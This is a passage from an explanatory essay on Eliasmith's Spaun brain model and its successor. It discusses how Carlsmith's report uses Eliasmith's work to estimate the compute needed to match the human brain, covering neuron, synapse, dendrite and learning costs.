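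Eliasmith told Science News that Spaun's human-like quirks, such as taking longer to count to higher numbers, were "the kind of thing we couldn't program in". Spaun's builders kept its parameters fixed across all eight tasks, so they couldn't adjust them to match each experiment separately. They used human experiments on other tasks to set how quickly its working memory fades.

This makes it unlikely that the team fitted the model to each result separately. But psychologists had known for decades that people remember the ends of a list best, so Spaun's designers knew what a good memory model should reproduce. New predictions are a stronger test. Spaun predicts that people answering questions about a list will make more mistakes about items near the middle but won't take longer over them. When Eliasmith wrote *Building a Behaving Brain*, he knew of nobody who had tested this.

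Where the weights come from matters less for how much compute a brain needs than for how intelligence arises. A network with a given set of weights performs the same operations whether it learned them or an engineer calculated them. But a human brain also needs the machinery to learn skills such as reading, driving and algebra, and Spaun's 2.5 million neurons include very little of it. The reinforcement learning task does at least show that weights can change in one part of the model without harming its performance on the other tasks.

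In 2012, Eliasmith told Popular Science, in *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever*, that he was working on a version of Spaun that would discover its own strategy for a task using only feedback on whether it was doing well or badly.

### A larger Spaun

Xuan Choo reorganised and rebuilt the model in a 2018 thesis, *Spaun 2.0*, which improved its accuracy on list memory and on the two tasks that require inferring a pattern. Choo then enabled the arm to adapt to unfamiliar forces, the visual system to process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the model to follow general instructions. The finished version had about 6.6 million neurons and performed 12 tasks.

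Eliasmith (2023), in *How to build a brain*, a talk with the same title as his book, gave slightly different figures of 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections. He said the new version recognised characters as accurately as people do and could sort images into 1,000 categories, though not as well as the best non-spiking networks. He also said the new version used spiking neurons throughout, while a small part of the original's motor system had not.

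Instructions let an experimenter combine familiar operations in new ways. For example, the model can follow an instruction to draw an 8 whenever a picture of a police car appears. In the most complicated demonstration, it worked out from two examples (1 becomes 3, and 2 becomes 4) that the rule was to add two. It then drew the second digit of the list 4 7 2, added two to every digit to get 6 9 4, and added two to the position it had just answered a question about, giving 4. This is more flexible than the original eight tasks, but the model is still limited to a small vocabulary of instructions that its designers gave it.

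The new version has about two and a half times as many neurons as the original and performs four more tasks. The tasks share most of their circuits, and the colour images contain about 250 times as many numbers as the original images. Some new abilities need large new populations of neurons, while others mostly reuse existing populations, so dividing the extra neurons by the four extra tasks would not give a meaningful number of neurons per task.

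In 2023, Eliasmith still called Spaun the world's largest functional brain model, but also "too tiny" to be the last word. Most newer projects have taken different approaches. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of the adult fruit fly's brain with 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and more than 50 million connections. Its builders took the wiring from electron microscope images of a real fly, whereas Spaun's builders calculated theirs from the tasks they wanted it to do. The same review describes BAAIWorm, a simulated roundworm whose nervous system, body and surroundings affect one another, although it includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. In MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animal learning, enables new discovery*, researchers describe a model that learned a task much as animals do, and say they are expanding it to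 handle more kinds of tasks. These models address some of Spaun's weaknesses, especially its hand-designed wiring and limited learning, but none performs a comparable range of cognitive tasks.

### What the neuron count shows

Spaun shows that 2.5 million simple spiking neurons can perform these eight tasks this accurately if people who know the tasks design the connections. This supports the idea that simple neuron models can carry out cognitive tasks.

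Spaun's 2.5 million neurons, like the neuron counts derived from the NEF, are not a minimum. Eliasmith's team wanted a model that resembled the brain's anatomy and could be compared with its activity, not the smallest network that could pass the tests. Eliasmith acknowledged that ordinary AI programs, which did not simulate any neurons, could already do most of the tasks one at a time.

We also can't work out how much compute human cognition needs by scaling Spaun up. Colombo quotes Eliasmith's warning that scaling "can seldom be fully characterized as 'more of the same'", and recounts his example. In 1962, researchers gave an elephant named Tusko a dose of LSD that they had scaled up by body weight from the doses given to cats and monkeys. Tusko collapsed within five minutes and died less than two hours later, because body weight was the wrong thing to scale by.

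Spaun has about 1/34,000 of the human brain's neurons but represents about 1/50 of its areas. At the same number of neurons per area, a model of the whole brain would have 125 million neurons, nearly 700 times fewer than a person has. A more efficient design might be able to do without the extra neurons, or people might need them for everything Spaun can't do. Spaun's performance on its eight tasks doesn't show which, because those tasks cover only a small part of human cognition.

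## The compute: what Spaun costs to run and how Carlsmith's report uses it

Eliasmith's team published Spaun's neuron model and its numbers of neurons and connections, which is enough to estimate roughly how much compute it needs. Spaun's 2.5 million neurons need between 1.3e10 and 3.3e10 FLOP/s, using the 5 to 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond that Carlsmith takes from Izhikevich. A V100 graphics chip can perform several thousand times that.

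The compute needed for Spaun's 8 billion connections depends on how the software handles them. It can do one addition whenever a spike arrives, or it can update every connection at every time step, including those carrying no spike. The table shows the compute for Spaun and for a version scaled up to the size of the brain.

| What the computer does | Spaun | Scaled to 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
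| Updates every neuron each millisecond, at 5 to 13 FLOPs | 1.3e10 to 3.3e10 FLOP/s | 4e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Does one addition per spike per connection, at 1 spike per second | 8e9 FLOP/s | 3e14 FLOP/s |
| Does one operation per connection each millisecond | 8e12 FLOP/s | 3e17 FLOP/s |

The scaled-up figure for neurons is close to the 1e15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient, but it doesn't independently confirm his estimate. Scaling up by neuron count cancels out Spaun's size, so a model with ten neurons would give the same answer. The result is the brain's neuron count multiplied by Izhikevich's figure for compute per neuron, which is how Carlsmith reached one of his own figures.

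The last two rows differ a thousandfold, although they describe the same network with the same spikes. NEF software can avoid both methods by factoring the weights. If each of Spaun's populations represented ten numbers, encoding them would take about 2.5e10 multiplications per second, roughly as many operations as updating the neurons.

### Why running time is a poor measure

The time a simulation takes on a particular machine is a poor guide to how many FLOP/s it requires. For example, Carlsmith reports Izhikevich's estimate that running his brain-sized simulation in real time would take about a million processors at 384 gigahertz, or 4e17 clock cycles per second. But updating the 100 billion neurons takes only 1.3e15 FLOP/s, about 300 times less, by Izhikevich's own figure of 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. Some of the remaining cycles went to synapses, and some to regenerating the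 model's anatomy at every step.

Simulating one kind of machine on another also wastes compute. Carlsmith describes a program that simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million cycles per second, while the simulation ran at about a thousand on a computer running at about a billion.

Hardware built for spiking neurons reduces some of this waste, but its size doesn't translate directly into FLOP/s either. The best result reported for the NEF on a SpiNNaker machine is 2,000 neurons per processor core. If every core matched that, Spaun would need 1,250 cores. That number depends on each core's memory and the traffic between cores as well as on arithmetic.

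### What Eliasmith told Carlsmith

Carlsmith interviewed Eliasmith while researching his report, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019) summarises the interview. Eliasmith described the later, enlarged version of Spaun.

Eliasmith starts with simple neurons and adds detail only when a model fails without it. His models had reproduced many kinds of behaviour and physiological data without complex neurons. He thought this success would be much less likely if the brain performed the same tasks using mechanisms that his models left out.

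The strength of this argument depends on how likely Spaun would have been to succeed if real neurons were much more complicated. It would probably still have been quite likely to achieve its task scores, because a capable designer could use the NEF to make simple neurons recognise digits regardless of how the brain does it.

The physiological data are better evidence, because a model can pass a digit test without realistic firing patterns. Eliasmith said that models like Spaun reproduce firing statistics, frequency profiles and the percentages of neurons that respond to different stimuli. But these are averages over many cells, and quite different cells could produce similar averages.

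He also thought that a model with roughly Spaun's level of detail, perhaps with some extra processing in the dendrites, would match human cognitive performance if scaled to the size of the brain. His opinion is informed by building such models, but he also has a professional interest in their being adequate. He added that researchers were very far from being able to test what a model needs to reproduce human behaviour at that scale.

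Even if he is right, the level of detail doesn't determine the compute. In the table above, estimates based on the same simple neurons and synapses range from under 1e15 to about 3e17 FLOP/s. Eliasmith said that synapses take three or four orders of magnitude more compute than neurons because there are so many more of them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019) records a similar view from Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, who expected the compute needed to determine when neurons fire to be "in the noise".

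That is true if the computer updates every synapse at every step, but not if it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one addition per spike, Spaun's roughly 3,200 connections per neuron require as much compute as the neuron only when the average firing rate reaches about 2 to 4 spikes per second. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the neurons require more. Carlsmith recognized this problem and estimated the compute for firing decisions separately, at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses.

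### How the report uses his work

Carlsmith bases none of his main estimates on Spaun. He cites Eliasmith on at least seven points, mostly in endnotes that quote the 2019 conversation, and uses Eliasmith's views to judge whether particular details of the brain would increase the compute needed.

Spaun itself matters most on the question of time steps. In 1998, David Hansel and colleagues showed that some standard numerical methods need very small steps to reproduce how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise. Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example. Steps that small would multiply the compute needed to update neurons by a thousand, to about 1e18 FLOP/s, which is above the top of his range. He answers that Eliasmith's simulations use steps of 1 millisecond and still recognise numbers and predict sequences. This is a fair use of Spaun, since a working model can show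 that a coarse step is enough for the tasks it performs, though not for every task. Neurons in an owl's auditory system, for example, respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds.

Eliasmith told Carlsmith that he often uses a learning rule that changes each weight according to the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and an error signal. Each update takes three to five operations, and Eliasmith said that the total compute depends on how often the updates happen. If they happen only when spikes arrive, the brain's 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second would require 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s. If every synapse updates every millisecond, learning would require 3e17 to 5e18 FLOP/s.

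Eliasmith's learning rule takes little compute, but this is weak evidence that human learning does too, because Spaun does so little learning. Pearlmutter reached a similarly low estimate by analogy with backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks. Backpropagation roughly doubles the compute needed to run them, and he guessed that learning in the brain would do the same. Carlsmith also considers a model of synapses by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, which gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new learning doesn't quickly erase old memories. He estimates, very tentatively, that it would need 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one number per synapse. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, which is well above what Eliasmith's rule needs.

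Real synapses are also unreliable, so a spike may not release any neurotransmitter. Eliasmith said that nearly all his models work with random synapses but then need more synapses, so he leaves the randomness out. Carlsmith cites this to support his guess that randomness adds little to the compute needed. It may even justify a lower estimate, because if the brain uses extra synapses to average out noise, a computer without the noise could use fewer. Erik De Schutter, another neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

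Some neurons are joined by gap junctions, channels that let electrical signals pass directly between cells. Eliasmith suggested modelling each one as a connection that updates at every time step. A synapse that receives one spike per second needs only one update per second, so a gap junction would take about a thousand times as much compute. He and Pearlmutter expected the total compute for gap junctions to stay small because they are rare. They would have to be about a thousand times rarer than synapses just to need no more compute in total than the synapses do.

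Carlsmith also asked how accurately a model must predict a neuron's spikes. Eliasmith said there was no "magical answer", because researchers choose a measure, fit their model to it and then judge the model by the same measure. He said simple models had often beaten complex ones in spike-prediction contests, because complex models have more parameters and so are more likely to fit noise in the data. He singled out the exponential integrate-and-fire model, which is somewhat more realistic than the neuron model in Spaun. Izhikevich wrote in 2004 that basic integrate-and-fire models lack even the most fundamental properties of cortical neurons, such as firing more slowly when an input continues, and that modellers should avoid them "by all means". Spaun performs its eight tasks without those properties, but Izhikevich's description of single neurons still holds.

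The remaining citation concerns what "the brain's FLOP/s" means. Eliasmith said that no single model can be called *the* model of how the brain works, because the right level of detail depends on the question. In an appendix, Carlsmith agrees that nobody has found a level of description that would give the brain one true FLOP/s figure.

### What dendrites might add

Spaun's neurons simply add up their inputs, but the dendrites of real neurons may process groups of inputs before passing them on. Eliasmith believes they probably do. His models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and he said that certain kinds of dendritic processing would reduce the number considerably. He estimated that including this processing might double the compute.

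An example from Carlsmith shows why the increase could be small. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and applying a curved response function takes 10. A simple neuron adds its inputs and applies the function once, for 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead divided among ten sections of dendrite, each section adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body does the same with the ten results. The total is 1,120 FLOPs, only 11 percent more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of such sections can't exceed the number of inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises about elevenfold.

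But the example counts computation for all 1,000 inputs at every step. If the computer processes inputs only when spikes arrive, and each input receives one spike per second, it processes an average of one spike per millisecond. The simple neuron then needs about 11 FLOPs per millisecond. A neuron with 100 sections of dendrite, each using 10 FLOPs every millisecond, needs over 1,000. For the whole brain, that is about 1e17 FLOP/s, which is barely within Carlsmith's range. A program might avoid much of this computation by skipping sections that have received no new input.

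Eliasmith's experience with attention also makes it harder to scale up from Spaun to the human brain. If one real neuron can do the work of ten simple ones, the brain's 86 billion neurons are equivalent to 860 billion of Spaun's, and the compute needed to update them rises to between 4e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s.

The network that David Beniaguev's group used to imitate a single cortical neuron takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. At that rate, Spaun's neurons would need 5e16 FLOP/s, over a million times the figure in the table. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev's group removed that effect from the simulated cell, a much smaller network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell.

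Some of the compute comes from the imitation itself. The network's first layer processes 35 points in time for each of 1,278 inputs and accounts for about 60 percent of the arithmetic. Most of those inputs are silent at any moment, and skipping all the silent ones would reduce the whole-brain figure from 2e21 to about 7e20 FLOP/s, which is still very large.

A network's size also doesn't show how much useful work the cell does. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer can, even though predicting the hurricane may take one. Beniaguev's group proposed testing the cell's abilities directly by teaching a single living cortical neuron to classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence against treating neurons as simply as Spaun does, since Spaun uses a whole visual hierarchy for the same task. The BioSpaun experiments don't show how much work a neuron can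 do, because their designers set up the dendrites to behave simply.

### Success on chosen tasks

Spaun's designers chose tasks that they could break down into operations the NEF can build. Success on those tasks might not carry over to tasks that nobody yet knows how to break down. Carlsmith calls this a selection effect. Some tasks may have no simple models because simple models fail on them.

He gives the example of a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms that move a crab's stomach muscles. Fairly simple models reproduce the rhythms well. But Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit for decades, told him that its biological details also help it move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. Anyone who tested only the rhythms would have concluded that the details didn't matter.

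Another possible explanation for the pattern of successes is that researchers can more easily measure what goes into and out of the eye, or a circuit that drives muscles, than what happens deep in the cortex. They would then have better models of the accessible parts even if all neurons were equally simple. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar bias in his own research, since the experts he interviewed, including Eliasmith and Pearlmutter, were probably more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general.

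### Modelling groups of neurons

Other evidence suggests that a computer needs less detail than even Spaun's simple neurons provide. Carlsmith cites Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, who report that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If so, a program might track about ten numbers instead of simulating each neuron. Carlsmith thought this could lower the estimate substantially, perhaps to below 1e13 FLOP/s, and put it at the top of his list for further research.

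The NEF shows how this could work, because it starts with numbers and then adds neurons to represent them. At 100 neurons per number, Spaun's 2.5 million neurons represent about 25,000 numbers. Even at 10 FLOPs per number per millisecond, updating these numbers would take 2.5e8 FLOP/s, at least 50 times less than updating the neurons. The calculations that link the numbers would take additional compute.

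Spaun's designers could make this saving because they decided what each population represents, whereas nobody knows this for most of the brain. The ten dimensions may also partly reflect the tasks the animals were doing, since laboratory tasks are usually very simple and a harder one might use more of the network's capacity.

### Comparison with AI models

AI models show what a similar amount of compute can do in a system that doesn't have to resemble a brain. Carlsmith cites EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 1e9 FLOPs per image. It sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories, and its top five guesses include the right answer about 95 percent of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. At ten images per second, it uses 1e10 FLOP/s, slightly less than Spaun's neurons. Spaun also has memory and controls an arm, but its vision handles little more than digits.

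Carlsmith extended this comparison to the whole brain by guessing what share of the visual cortex such a classifier replaces and how much larger it would have to be to match human vision. He got 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, which closely matches his mechanistic estimate, but he says he had almost no basis for one of the guesses.

Carlsmith's 2020 report gave examples of tasks a human brain can do, including solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. Language models now do work of this kind, which is far beyond anything Spaun can attempt. For each token, or piece of a word, that it produces, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens per second therefore performs about 1e13 FLOP/s,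 plus some extra for keeping track of long texts. This is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, though these numbers are illustrative and models vary widely in size and speed.

This is stronger evidence than Spaun that difficult intellectual work can be done with modest compute. It doesn't show how the brain does that work, or how much compute is needed for everything else a brain does, such as controlling a body while continuing to learn. It also leaves out the compute needed to find the weights. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as many. Spaun's designers avoided most of that training compute by working out what each part of the model should compute.
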